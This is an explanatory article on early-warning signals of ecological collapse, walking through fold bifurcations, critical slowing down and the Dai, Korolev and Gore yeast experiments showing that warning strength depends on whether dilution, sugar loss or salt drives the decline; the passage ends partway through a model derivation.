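# How the choice of environmental driver changes the performance of early-warning signals

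## Tipping points, recovery and the statistics that warn of collapse

Early-warning signals are statistics that researchers compute from measurements of a system, such as the size of a fish stock or the amount of algae in a lake, to judge whether it is nearing collapse. A population can decline because people harvest it more heavily, because its food runs short or for many other reasons. Does a signal that worked under one cause of decline also work under another?

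Most of these statistics rely on the fact that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach collapse, which makes their fluctuations larger and longer. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, found that the statistics also depend on the cause of decline. They rose more when the researchers diluted laboratory yeast more and more heavily than when they took away its sugar. The paper explains the difference by how fast a system recovers and how large a loss it can survive.

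### Two stable states and the fold bifurcation

Some systems can settle into either of two states under the same outside conditions. A shallow lake, for instance, may stay clear and full of plants or turbid and full of algae. The driver is the outside condition, such as nutrient inflow, whose change pushes the system from one state towards the other.

A harvested population makes a convenient example. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), a review that set out much of the theory, used the equation

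dX/dt = X(1 − X/K) − cX²/(X² + 1)

Here X is the population density, K is the density that the habitat can support (10 in their example) and c is the maximum harvest rate, which acts as the driver. The first term is growth and the second is harvest, and the population is at equilibrium when they cancel. At c = 2 there are three equilibria above zero, at densities of 7.32, 2.00 and 0.68. A population at 7.32 or 0.68 returns there after a small disturbance. The equilibrium at 2.00 is unstable and marks the border between survival and collapse. If a storm cuts the population from 7.32 to 2.1, it climbs back to 7.32, but if the storm cuts it to 1.9, it sinks to 0.68.

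Heavier harvesting lowers the upper stable equilibrium and raises the unstable one. Solving the equation for three harvest rates gives these values:

| Harvest rate c | Upper stable equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Distance between them | Recovery rate at the stable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 5.32 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 2.15 | 0.19 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

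The two equilibria meet and vanish in a fold bifurcation just above c = 2.60. A population that passes this point drops from about 4.8 to about 0.44, the only stable density left. Lowering the harvest to c = 2.5 does not reverse the collapse, because the low state is still stable there. In this model, the population recovers only when c falls below about 1.79, a dependence on history called hysteresis.

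### Stability and resilience

A population can be pictured as a ball in a valley, with a ridge on one side and a lower valley beyond it. The ball's horizontal position represents population density, and the ball has no momentum, so its speed depends only on the slope beneath it. The valley floor is the stable equilibrium and the top of the ridge is the unstable one. As the driver worsens, the floor flattens and the ridge moves closer, until at the fold the valley disappears and the ball rolls into the lower one.

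*Stability* is the curvature of the ground at the valley floor. The more sharply the ground curves up, the faster a nudged ball returns. The recovery rate λ measures this speed. After one unit of time, a small deviation x from equilibrium shrinks to xe^(−λ). In the harvested population at c = 2.5, λ = 0.19, so a deviation shrinks by about 17% per unit of time.

*Resilience* is the horizontal distance r from the valley floor to the ridge, which is the largest sudden loss the population can survive. At c = 2.5, it is 2.15. This distance suits shocks that remove a fixed number of individuals. Dai and colleagues note that the ratio of the two equilibria may be the better measure for shocks that remove a fixed share of the population.

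The literature uses "resilience" for both properties. The ecologist C. S. Holling separated them in the 1970s, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still use his terms: "engineering resilience" is the rate of return to equilibrium, and "ecological resilience" is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb. Many papers just write "resilience". *Criticality and reduced dynamical resilience in PM2.5 pollution systems* (2026), a study of fine-particle air pollution, defines it as the rate at which disturbances decay, which is stability in the sense above. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) lists several measures of resilience, including the size of the basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which a system returns to a given state), the distance to its edge, its depth and the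 rate of return. Scheffer and colleagues described a system far from its tipping point as having large resilience "in two respects", a large basin and a fast recovery. This wording is harmless when basin size and recovery speed rise and fall together, but when they don't, a statement such as "resilience fell" is ambiguous.

### Critical slowing down

The recovery rate falls to zero at a fold bifurcation. Very close to the fold, a suitable choice of units turns every system of this kind into the same equation, dx/dt = μ − x², where μ is the distance of the driver from its critical value. The equilibria lie at +√μ, which is stable, and −√μ, which is unstable, so the resilience is r = 2√μ. The slope of the right-hand side, −2x, equals −2√μ at the stable equilibrium, so small deviations decay at the recovery rate λ = 2√μ. As μ shrinks to zero, so does λ, and disturbances take ever longer to fade,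 which is called critical slowing down.

The square root reduces the notice an observer gets, because the recovery rate falls fastest near the fold. When the driver has covered three quarters of the distance from μ = 1 to the fold, the recovery rate has only halved, from 2 to 1. It reaches a tenth of its starting value when the driver has covered 99% of the distance. The harvested population's recovery rate also falls fastest near the fold. Raising c from 2.0 to 2.5 cuts it by a factor of about 2.5, and the last step from 2.5 to 2.6 cuts it by a factor of 5. According to *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), the recovery rate varies with the square root of the distance at a fold, but in direct proportion to the distance at several other common types of bifurcation.

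### From recovery rate to variation and autocorrelation

An experimenter can measure λ directly by disturbing a system slightly and timing its return. This is rarely possible in a fishery, but weather, disease and chance births and deaths constantly disturb natural populations, and the resulting fluctuations contain information about the recovery rate.

Let x(t) be the deviation from equilibrium at observation t, and suppose that a fresh random disturbance arrives between one observation and the next:

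x(t+1) = ρx(t) + noise, with ρ = e^(−λ)

The noise has mean zero and variance σ². The factor ρ is the share of today's deviation that remains tomorrow. Statisticians call this model a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1).

Its variance follows in two lines. The noise is independent of the current deviation, so the variance of x(t+1) is ρ² times the variance of x(t), plus σ². If the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, the two variances are equal, and V = ρ²V + σ² gives

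V = σ²/(1 − ρ²)

The correlation between successive observations is ρ, and between observations k steps apart it is ρ^k = e^(−λk). It therefore falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a time of 1/λ, called the autocorrelation time.

In a system that recovers quickly, with λ = 1, ρ is 0.37, the variance is 1.16σ² and the autocorrelation time is 1. If λ falls to 0.2, ρ rises to 0.82, the variance to 3.03σ² and the autocorrelation time to 5. The effect of each disturbance now lasts longer, so new disturbances add to what remains of earlier ones, even though the disturbances themselves have not changed.

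The same loss of stability changes the two indicators by different amounts. In this example the autocorrelation time grows fivefold, while the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, grows by only 62%. Researchers often divide the standard deviation by the mean to obtain the coefficient of variation (CV). A rise in CV can reflect a smaller mean as well as slower recovery, since the mean usually falls as conditions worsen. If σ is 5 individuals and the mean drops from 100 to 60 while λ falls from 1 to 0.2, the CV rises from 0.054 to 0.145, a factor of 2.7. Slightly more than half of that increase comes from the smaller mean.

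A rise in variance is a reliable sign of slower recovery only if σ, the size of the disturbances, stays constant. If σ doubles while the recovery rate λ stays at 1, the variance rises to 4.63 times the original σ², which is more than it reached when λ fell to a fifth. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes regard this as a practical danger for ecological monitoring because a more variable climate enlarges the disturbances. They add that a change of measuring instrument can also produce a false trend. In the AR(1) model, the autocorrelation ρ does not depend on σ, so it is worth checking as well as variance.

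An analyst with a single record usually tracks the indicators over time by computing them within a moving window. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) removed the slow trend in the mean and then, for their main examples, used windows half as long as the whole record. Dai and colleagues needed no window because they grew many replicate cultures in the laboratory and computed the statistics across them each day.

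### The inference behind the warning

The formulas in the derivation all contain λ but not r, so the indicators measure the curvature at the valley floor rather than the distance to the ridge. The manager of a fishery mostly wants to know that distance, because it decides whether the stock survives the next bad year. Reading rising variation as a sign of growing danger therefore assumes that stability and resilience fall together. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) make the same distinction in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*. They call critical slowing down a "local" measure, because it concerns the immediate neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the smallest shock that can tip the system a "nonlocal" one.

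The assumption has decent support. Near a fold it follows mathematically, because λ and r both shrink with √μ and so stay in proportion. Scheffer and colleagues analysed a simple model in which the recovery rate equals the size of the basin times a constant, and reported that in more realistic models the two still move in the same direction, often almost in proportion. The harvested population fits this pattern well, with a recovery rate about 0.09 times its resilience in all three rows of the table, even at c = 2.0, some way from the fold.

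That example has only one driver, though, and the mathematical result holds only close to the fold. Managers need a warning earlier, while r is still large, because a drought or an epidemic can push a population over the ridge when the fold is still some way off. In that region, the link between stability and resilience has to be established empirically and may differ between drivers. Dai and colleagues showed with a model of their yeast that this link can even reverse when two drivers change at once.

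### Kendall's τ as a measure of trend

One high reading of an indicator means little by itself. Researchers look for a rise over time, and they usually measure it with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the readings and their order in time. Take every possible pair of readings. A pair is concordant if the later reading is higher and discordant if it is lower. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs)/(all pairs)

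Kendall's τ runs from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. Five successive CV readings of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.18 form ten pairs. Nine are concordant and one (0.12 followed by 0.11) is discordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Chance alone can produce a positive τ. *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* (Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu, 2022) gives the variance of τ as 2(2n + 5)/[9n(n − 1)] for n independent readings without any trend. With 12 readings, the standard deviation is 0.22, so chance could plausibly produce a τ of 0.3 but would be unlikely to produce one of 0.7.

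Overlapping windows share most of their data with their neighbours, so their readings are not independent, and large values of τ occur far more often by chance. Chen and colleagues simulated the harvested population 400 times with c fixed at 1.1, where the population was not approaching collapse. A value of τ at the 90th percentile with windows of 5% of the record was only at the 60th percentile with windows of 50%. They recommend a modified significance test that accounts for the correlation between readings.

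Sparse data cause the opposite error. When Chen and colleagues raised c from 0.6 to 1.1 and kept 200 observations or fewer from each run, the values of τ scattered evenly around zero, as they would with no trend. The test was hard because the recovery rate falls only from about 0.87 to 0.76 over that range, but monitoring programmes meant to give early warning face a similar task.

Kendall's τ also ignores the size of a change. A CV that rises from 0.100 to 0.104 without a reversal scores 1, the same as a CV that triples without one. A higher τ under one driver than under another therefore means that the indicator rose more consistently. It does not show whether the indicator rose further or how much resilience the population had lost.

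## Yeast driven to collapse by dilution, by sugar loss and by salt

Yeast that lives on sucrose (table sugar) digests it outside the cell. Invertase, an enzyme in the cell wall, splits the sucrose into glucose and fructose, and about 99% of these simpler sugars drift away to other cells, according to *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013). Cells in a dense culture feed on the sugar their neighbours release, but in a sparse culture most of that sugar disperses in the liquid and the cells grow slowly on the 1% or so that they keep. If the sucrose is dilute enough, a single laboratory yeast cell cannot start a culture at all, according to *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* (2011). Slow growth becomes fatal when an experimenter dilutes the culture every day. If one five-hundredth of the culture goes into fresh medium at each transfer, the cells must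 multiply 500-fold before the next transfer to maintain their numbers. A dense culture can do this, but a sparse one begins each day sparser than the last and soon dies out. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, and the density that separates survival from extinction is the unstable equilibrium.

### The 2012 dilution experiment

Jeff Gore's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this threshold to test early-warning theory in 2012. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues grew yeast at eight dilution factors between 250 and 1,600. They diluted each culture by its assigned factor every day, so a higher factor acted as a higher death rate. At 250, the yeast always reached a stable density. From 500 upwards, the outcome depended on whether the starting density was above or below a dividing density,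 and some replicates that started close to it recovered while others died out by chance. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the dividing density climbed, until the two met in a fold bifurcation near 1,600.

The team then checked that populations nearer the fold were more fragile. They exposed cultures at four dilution factors between 250 and 825 to an added 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. The cultures at low dilution factors recovered, and those at high factors went extinct.

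To look for warning signs, the team let cultures settle at each dilution factor and tracked at least 46 replicates for five days. The coefficient of variation (CV) rose more than fourfold as the cultures approached the fold. The standard deviation more than doubled, so part of the rise in CV came from the falling mean. The autocorrelation time grew from under two days to more than a week. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry that some theorists had proposed as another indicator, did not change systematically. Stephen Carpenter, an ecologist at the University of Wisconsin who later edited the 2015 paper for its journal, told MIT News that the study's biggest contribution was to locate the threshold and measure the warning signs in the same system. He said that many natural systems are too complicated for anyone to measure their resilience.

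Other researchers have since confirmed the main features. Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu repeated the dilution experiment in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018). Their yeast persisted at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and a model fitted to their measurements put the fold at about 1,505. The exact position seems to depend on the strain and the procedure, though. Sanchez and Gore abruptly moved six invertase-producing cultures from a dilution factor of 667 to 1,739, above both of these estimates, and all six survived.

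Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023) reanalysed the 2012 data in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*. They reproduced the rise in variance and CV, and found the rise in variance significant from a dilution factor of 1,133. The autocorrelation time, however, first dropped and then climbed sharply just before the fold, so it gave a late warning even under dilution.

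### Two gradual declines

The 2012 work had tested only one cause of decline. For the 2015 paper, Dai and colleagues gradually raised dilution in one experiment and gradually lowered sucrose in another.

| | Rising dilution | Falling sucrose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level of the driver | Dilution factor 500 | 5% sucrose |
| Change per day | 10% increase | 20% decrease |
| Final level of the driver | 2,527 on day 21 | 0.05% on day 24 |
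| Condition held constant | 2% sucrose | Dilution factor 500 |
| Estimated tipping point | Day 16, at a factor of 1,569 | Day 20, at 0.11% sucrose |
| Kendall's τ for CV | 0.71 (P = 0.00007) | 0.59 (P = 0.0002) |
| Kendall's τ for autocorrelation time | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

Each culture had a volume of a fifth of a millilitre and grew for 23 hours between transfers in a 96-well plate. The researchers estimated each culture's density daily from how much light it blocked. Each experiment began with a few days at the driver's starting level so that the populations could stabilise, and included a control group that stayed at that level throughout.

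Each declining group contained 36 replicates. Dai and colleagues analysed 20 of them, leaving out those at the edges of the plates to keep conditions uniform. Each day they computed the CV across these 20 cultures. They calculated the autocorrelation by correlating the 20 densities on one day with those of the same cultures on the next.

The researchers dated the start of the collapse to the day when the ratio of the population's density to the previous day's density fell below 0.5. This ratio stays close to one in a constant environment and slightly below one while conditions worsen slowly, but the population falls rapidly once the stable equilibrium has vanished.

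The CV rose before collapse in both experiments and showed no trend in the constant-environment group. Under rising dilution, both indicators had increased substantially at least three days before the tipping point. The non-significant τ of 0.27 for autocorrelation time is compatible with this increase, because Kendall's τ is high when an indicator climbs steadily but can stay low when the rise comes late. For example, if an indicator fluctuates without a trend for 13 days and then reaches a new high on each of the last three, those three days account for 42 of the 120 possible pairs. The other 78 pairs roughly cancel, so τ is only about 0.35.

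Small samples also make autocorrelation time a noisy measure. If the true correlation between successive days is 0.5, the autocorrelation time is 1.4 days. An estimate of that correlation from 20 cultures has a standard error of about 0.17. An estimate one standard error too low (0.33) gives an autocorrelation time of 0.9 days, and one that is too high by the same amount (0.67) gives 2.5 days.

Both τ values were higher under dilution, but the gaps are weak evidence of a real difference between the drivers, and Dai and colleagues did not formally test them. As a rough check on the CV, suppose its τ values cover the days up to the tipping point, and so are based on 16 and 20 readings. For trendless records of these lengths, the standard deviation of τ is about 0.19 and 0.16, so the difference between two such values has a standard deviation of about 0.25. The observed difference is 0.12. The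 true uncertainty is probably larger, because the readings come from the same cultures each day and are not fully independent. The gradual runs show convincingly that the CV can warn of collapse under either driver, but not that it warns better under one of them.

### Why the gradual runs cannot settle the comparison

The two experiments also differed in speed and starting conditions, so more replicates would not have solved the problem. The dilution factor had to rise to about 3.2 times its starting value to reach the fold, which takes 12 days at 10% a day. Sucrose had to fall about 42-fold, which takes 17 days at 20% a day. The dilution cultures had 2% sucrose, while the sucrose-loss cultures began with 5%.

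How fast a driver changes matters because a population needs time to respond. The cultures in these runs were always declining towards an equilibrium that had just moved, and their fluctuations never had time to settle into the pattern for the current conditions. The delay is severe near the fold, where autocorrelation times exceeded a week in the 2012 experiment. In one week, the dilution factor nearly doubled in the gradual dilution run, and sucrose fell by almost four fifths in the other run. If one driver outpaces its population's response more than the other does, its indicators will look weaker for that reason alone.

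Evolution could also complicate runs of this length by changing how much dilution a culture can survive. At a dilution factor of 500, cells have to double about nine times a day, so three weeks amount to roughly 200 generations. When Sanchez and Gore mixed ordinary yeast with "cheaters" that make no invertase and live on sugar released by others, the population settled at a size less than 10% smaller, but the largest one-day dilution it could survive was about five times smaller. There is no sign that cheaters took over in the 2015 runs. The constant-environment group's steady indicators are also evidence against a large effect, but shorter experiments would still reduce the risk.

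The units raise a separate difficulty. One way to put the drivers on a common scale is to express each as a share of the distance to its fold. From the shared starting point of 500-fold dilution and 2% sucrose, one condition doubles the dilution factor to 1,000 and another halves the sucrose to 1%. With folds at a dilution factor of 1,600 and a sucrose level of 0.12%, their positions are as follows.

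| Condition | Share of the way to the fold, linear scale | Share of the way to the fold, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution factor 1,000 | 45% | 60% |
| Sucrose 1% | 53% | 25% |

The population with less sugar is closer to collapse on a linear scale, but the more diluted one is closer on a logarithmic scale. Neither scale is more natural, so a statement such as "the CV was higher halfway to the fold" depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dai and colleagues make the related point that a weak signal under sugar loss might only mean that the sucrose concentration was still too far from its threshold.

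### Populations under fixed conditions

Dai and colleagues removed the effect of the speed of environmental change by keeping each group of cultures in constant conditions until it stabilised, then measuring its fluctuations. A series of such groups, each in a slightly harsher environment, is equivalent to an infinitely slow environmental decline.

For dilution they reused the data from 2012, with factors of 500, 750, 1,000, 1,133, 1,266, 1,400 and 1,600 at 2% sucrose. For sugar they ran a new experiment at nine sucrose concentrations with the dilution factor fixed at 500. The number of replicates behind the indicators varied with the concentration:

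| Sucrose | Replicates analysed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 53 |
| 1% | 47 |
| 0.8% | 44 |
| 0.6% | 32 |
| 0.5% | 41 |
| 0.4% | 30 |
| 0.3% | 32 |
| 0.2% | 27 |
| 0.16% | 21 |

The researchers then estimated both equilibria under each condition. Populations stay near the stable equilibrium, so averaging the density of the settled replicates over five days gave its position. The researchers had to infer the position of the unstable equilibrium, where no population stays, from cultures that started at a range of densities and moved away from it.

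Dai and colleagues divided each culture's daily density by its density the day before, so a ratio above one means that the population grew despite the dilution. The ratio is below one in very sparse cultures. As density increases, it rises past one, peaks at an intermediate density where cooperation is most useful, and then falls back through one as the cells begin to compete for food. The first crossing is the unstable equilibrium and the second is the stable one. They fitted the rising part of this curve and read off the density at which it crossed one, using only densities above about 500 cells per microlitre because their measurements became inaccurate below that level.

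The difference between the two densities is the resilience r. In the Michigan experiment, Ghadami and colleagues used measurements at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300 to forecast that a population at 1,400 would settle at 57,500 cells per microlitre and die out if pushed below 24,800. Its resilience would be 32,700 cells per microlitre, or 57% of the population.

The researchers measured stability with the same kind of day-to-day comparison, but close to the stable equilibrium. They plotted each day's density against the previous day's and measured the slope of the curve at equilibrium. If the slope is 0.5, a culture 10,000 cells per microlitre above equilibrium today will be 5,000 above it tomorrow. The recovery rate λ is minus the natural logarithm of the slope, which here is 0.69 per day. With a slope of 0.9, the same culture would still be 9,000 above equilibrium the next day, and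 λ would be only 0.11 per day.

The researchers fitted densities between 0.5 and 1.5 times the equilibrium value and excluded as outliers cases in which a culture lost more than 33,000 cells per microlitre in a day. This procedure estimates λ from the average return of displaced populations, whereas the CV comes from the scatter among populations that have already settled. The recovery rate can therefore be used to check the explanation. If the researchers had derived λ from the fluctuations, low stability and a high CV would have been linked by construction.

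In these measurements, the folds occurred at a dilution factor of about 1,600 and a sucrose concentration of about 0.12%. Both values are close to those on the days the populations began to collapse in the gradual runs, when the dilution factor was 1,569 and the sucrose concentration was 0.11%. As in the gradual runs, CV and autocorrelation time increased under both drivers before the fold.

### Resilience as a common scale

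Because Dai and colleagues had measured both equilibria, they could plot each population's CV against its resilience, in cells per microlitre, instead of against the driver. Resilience has the same unit whether heavier dilution or a lack of sugar has reduced it, and it is zero at the fold in both cases. The plot can therefore be used to compare how far the CV has risen under each driver by the time a population has lost a given amount of resilience.

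The coefficient of variation (CV) rose more under dilution. The autocorrelation time gave a similar result, so differences in mean density or disturbance size, either of which can distort the CV, are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Direct measurements of recovery rate were consistent with this. On a plot of stability against resilience, the paths for both drivers start from the population at 500-fold dilution and 2% sucrose and end at the origin, where stability and resilience are both zero, but they differ in between. For the same loss of resilience, dilution reduced stability more than sugar loss did. Since the indicators respond to stability, this would explain why they gave a stronger warning under dilution.

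A warning threshold calibrated on past declines can overstate a population's safety if the next decline has a different cause. Suppose a manager learns from populations under rising mortality that, at a certain CV, a population is still resilient enough to leave time to act. If the next decline comes from a food shortage and follows the pattern of the yeast, the CV will still rise, but it will reach that level later, when the population can survive only a smaller shock.

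The result depends on how one measures resilience. The distance r counts the individuals that a population can lose, so it shrinks with the population, even if the population could still survive losing the same share of its members. Two populations with stable densities of 100,000 and 50,000 and unstable densities of 10,000 and 5,000 can both survive a 90% loss, but r is half as large for the second. Some shocks, such as dilution, remove a share of the population. Sanchez and Gore tested resilience with a single day of extra dilution, and their invertase-producing cultures recovered from a 32,000-fold dilution in place of the usual 667-fold one, which left about a fiftieth of the usual number of cells. The ratio of the two equilibria suits such shocks better, but Dai and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between drivers with it, so it is unclear whether the difference would be as large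 or even have the same sign.

### Salt as a third driver

A third driver makes a better test of the proposed explanation, because two drivers can differ for many reasons. If the stability–resilience path determines the strength of the warning signals, a driver whose path lies between those of dilution and sucrose should produce signals of intermediate strength.

Dai and colleagues applied salt as a lasting condition, whereas in 2012 it had been a one-day shock. They kept cultures at 0, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 millimoles of sodium chloride per litre, with 2% sucrose and a dilution factor of 500. The highest concentration was well below the lethal level. The experiment took less than a week, and they expected the yeast to adapt very little in that time.

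Salt makes growth harder by putting cells under osmotic stress, but it does not seem to produce a tipping point by itself. *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* (2020) describes experiments on yeast fed with glucose, which cells can absorb without first breaking it down outside the cell. In these experiments, population density had no significant effect on survival, and growth slowed gradually as the salt concentration rose. In the sucrose experiment, however, the populations lost both stability and resilience as salt increased and they approached a fold. The difference is probably due to the shared digestion of sucrose.

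The path for salt lay between the other two, and so did the rise in CV for a given loss of resilience. The explanation predicts this result, but with only three drivers, two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in six. The procedure for salt also differed slightly. The researchers measured density with another instrument, computed the CV over three days instead of five, and accepted a wider range of growth ratios when they fitted the unstable equilibrium. These differences may not have affected the ranking, but they make a small gap between the curves harder to interpret.

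### How firm the comparison is

No other laboratory is known to have repeated the comparison between drivers. The Michigan team varied only dilution, and Proverbio and colleagues reanalysed only the dilution data. The original comparison also appears in a 2014 conference abstract, *Correlation between stability and resilience in multiple deteriorating environments*, and as the third project in Dai's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse*, but these earlier accounts describe the same experiments and so add no independent support.

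Even within Gore's laboratory, the fixed-condition data on dilution and on sucrose came from separate experiments, the first published three years before the comparison. A change in handling between the two could look like a difference between drivers. Both experiments included 500-fold dilution at 2% sucrose, which gives the curves a common starting point, but agreement there would not rule out a difference that appeared only in harsher conditions. A stronger design would test both drivers side by side in the same plates.

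In the sucrose experiment, Dai and colleagues excluded wells at the plate edges and cultures whose density jumped by more than 20,000 cells per microlitre between days, presuming that pipetting errors had caused the jumps. This was sensible, but populations near a fold should fluctuate more, so a rule against large jumps may remove some of the fluctuations that the indicators are meant to detect. When the researchers put all the replicates back, the trends under falling sucrose were similar and the increases larger. This supports the existence of a warning, but leaves more doubt about the size of the gap between drivers, because the filter would exaggerate that gap if it weakened the sucrose signal more than the dilution signal. Plotting unfiltered CV against resilience for both drivers together would show whether this happened, but the supplement has no such plot.

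Sampling error is also considerable. For roughly normal data, the standard deviation of 21 cultures on one day has a standard error of about 16%, compared with about 10% for 53 cultures. Averaging over five days reduces the error, but not by much near the fold, where each day's deviations largely carry over to the next. The bands around the indicators in the gradual runs cover only the middle half of the resampled values, and a conventional 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide.

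Estimates of resilience also have errors, which grow relative to the resilience itself as the stable and unstable equilibria approach each other. For example, if the stable density is 50,000 with a standard error of 3,000 and the unstable density is 35,000 with a standard error of 4,000, the resilience is 15,000 with a standard error of 5,000, a third of its value. Points on the plot of CV against resilience can therefore be misplaced horizontally as well as vertically, and the relative horizontal error is largest for the points closest to collapse.

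Dai and colleagues also tried to connect the fixed-condition result with the gradual runs. They used the measured equilibria to estimate how much resilience had fallen over the ten days before each tipping point, and compared this with the change in CV. The CV again rose more under dilution, relative to the resilience lost. But they acknowledge that they could not fully separate this effect from the speed of the decline, and conclude only that the stability–resilience relation explains the gradual results "to some extent". The estimate also assumes that each culture's resilience equalled the equilibrium value for its current conditions, although the cultures were still adjusting to those conditions.

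The case for a difference between drivers therefore rests mainly on the fixed-condition experiments. In those, the CV, the autocorrelation time and the directly measured recovery rate all favour dilution, and the salt result fits the explanation. The difference is therefore probably real for this strain and procedure. Its size is much less certain, because the paper shows it as a gap between curves, without a number or a confidence interval. The data are in a public archive, so another team could resample the cultures from both experiments and estimate the gap at equal resilience.

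## Why two drivers take different paths to the same collapse

Very close to a fold bifurcation, stability and resilience shrink in proportion to each other, whichever driver pushed the system there. Farther away, one driver can remove most of a population's stability while leaving much of its resilience, and another can do the opposite.

### Close to the fold

The equation for a fold given earlier, dx/dt = μ − x², relied on a choice of units that hid a constant. With the constant restored, it reads

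dx/dt = μ − ax²

Here x is the population density, measured from the point where the two equilibria meet, and μ is again the driver's distance from the fold. The constant a describes how sharply growth falls off on either side of its peak. The equilibria now lie at ±√(μ/a), so the resilience is

r = 2√(μ/a)

The slope at the stable equilibrium is −2√(aμ), so the recovery rate is

λ = 2√(aμ)

Dividing λ by r removes μ and leaves

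λ = ar

Near the fold, then, a population that loses half its resilience also loses half its stability. But the constant a depends on the fold, and two drivers can take the same population to different folds. Heavy dilution collapses yeast while sugar is still plentiful, and lack of sugar collapses it while dilution is still mild, so a may differ between the two folds. If a is 0.00001 at one fold and 0.00002 at the other, a recovery rate of 0.2 per day corresponds to a resilience of 20,000 cells per microlitre at the first and 10,000 at the second.

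The derivation keeps only the squared term of the growth curve, and the neglected terms matter more as the equilibria move apart. Dai and colleagues derive the same proportionality in their supplement and stress that it is mathematically guaranteed only very close to the fold. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007) make a more general argument in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*. The recovery rate is positive when the equilibrium is stable and zero at the bifurcation, so by continuity it must fall somewhere in between. This argument doesn't establish how early recovery begins to slow or how much resilience remains by then.

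Van Nes and Scheffer also plotted recovery rate against distance to the unstable equilibrium in four simple ecological models, including a grazed population and a shallow lake. Dai and colleagues cite this work to support the assumption that the two are positively linked farther from the fold, but add that earlier studies largely ignored the possibility of several drivers.

The derivation also treats the system as having a single variable. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* explains that a larger system can often be reduced to one variable near a bifurcation, along the direction in which it recovers most slowly, but that this works poorly if the system recovers at similar rates in several directions. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), a larger system can still have a fold even when its warning signals no longer behave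 as the one-variable theory predicts. The yeast experiments fit the one-variable theory fairly well because fresh medium restores the sugar every day, so each day's density depends mainly on the previous day's.

### Convex and concave paths

On a plot with resilience on the horizontal axis and stability on the vertical axis, a healthy population sits at the upper right and the fold is at the origin. As the driver worsens, the population moves along a path toward the origin. The path is a straight line if stability and resilience always fall by the same percentage. A convex path curves below that line, and a concave path curves above it.

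Two invented paths show how much the shape matters. With r and λ both scaled to start at 1, the convex path is λ = 0.3r + 0.7r² and the concave path is λ = 1.7r − 0.7r². Both are nearly straight close to the origin, as the fold requires, with slopes of 0.3 and 1.7. Stability has halved by the time the population has lost 34% of its resilience on the convex path and 66% on the concave path. Since autocorrelation time is 1/λ, an observer waiting for it to double would get the warning while most of the resilience remained on the convex path, but after most of it had gone on the concave path.

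If we picture the system as a ball in a valley, a driver with a convex path flattens the valley floor while the ridge is still far away, whereas a driver with a concave path brings the ridge closer while the floor is still steep. In the concave case, the ball returns quickly from small nudges, so its fluctuations resemble those of a stable system, but a moderately large push can send it over the ridge.

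Stability has to reach zero on the concave path too, so its indicators rise steeply at the end. Dai and colleagues caution against relying on this late rise, because a storm or drought may cause the population to collapse before it happens. They also point out that the starting position does not matter. If rising mortality replaces a shortage of food halfway through a decline, stability begins to fall faster relative to resilience.

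Some populations die out through an unlucky run of small disturbances instead of one large shock. The risk then depends on the depth of the valley, which is λr²/6 for the near-fold equation, so both λ and r matter. The convex path still gives the stronger warning. On the two invented paths, when λr² has fallen to an eighth of its starting value, stability has fallen to 39% of its starting value on the convex path but only to 62% on the concave one.

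### A model of one day's growth

Dai and colleagues used a simple model of their yeast to see how a driver could produce one shape or the other. In the model, cells rest for a few hours after each transfer, then grow exponentially at a slow rate while the culture is sparse. Once the density passes a threshold, they grow faster because they share enough digested sugar, then slow down as the culture fills up. At the end of each day, the experimenter dilutes the culture and the cycle starts again.

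For a density N, growth after the lag follows

dN/dt = γ_low N, if N is below N_c

dN/dt = γ_high N(1 − N/K), if N is between N_c and K

The supplement to the 2015 paper gives these values for the starting point of the simulations:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T_lag | Lag before growth starts | 2.97 hours |
| γ_low | Growth rate below the threshold | 0.3 per hour |
| γ_high | Growth rate above the threshold, before crowding | 0.4 per hour |
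| N_c | Threshold density | 276 cells per microlitre |
| K | Carrying capacity, the density at which growth stops | 176,000 cells per microlitre |
| DF | Dilution factor | 600 |

Each daily cycle lasts 23 hours, which leaves 20.03 hours for growth. The ecologist Carl Boettiger worked out the solution in an online notebook and turned it into code (Boettiger (2015), in *Dai Model*). A culture that ends one day at density n starts the next at n/DF. If this is below the threshold, slow growth lasts for

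t_c = ln(N_c × DF/n)/γ_low

hours. Provided that the culture reaches the threshold in time, its density at the end of the day is

f(n) = K/[1 + (K/N_c − 1)e^(−γ_high(20.03 − t_c))]

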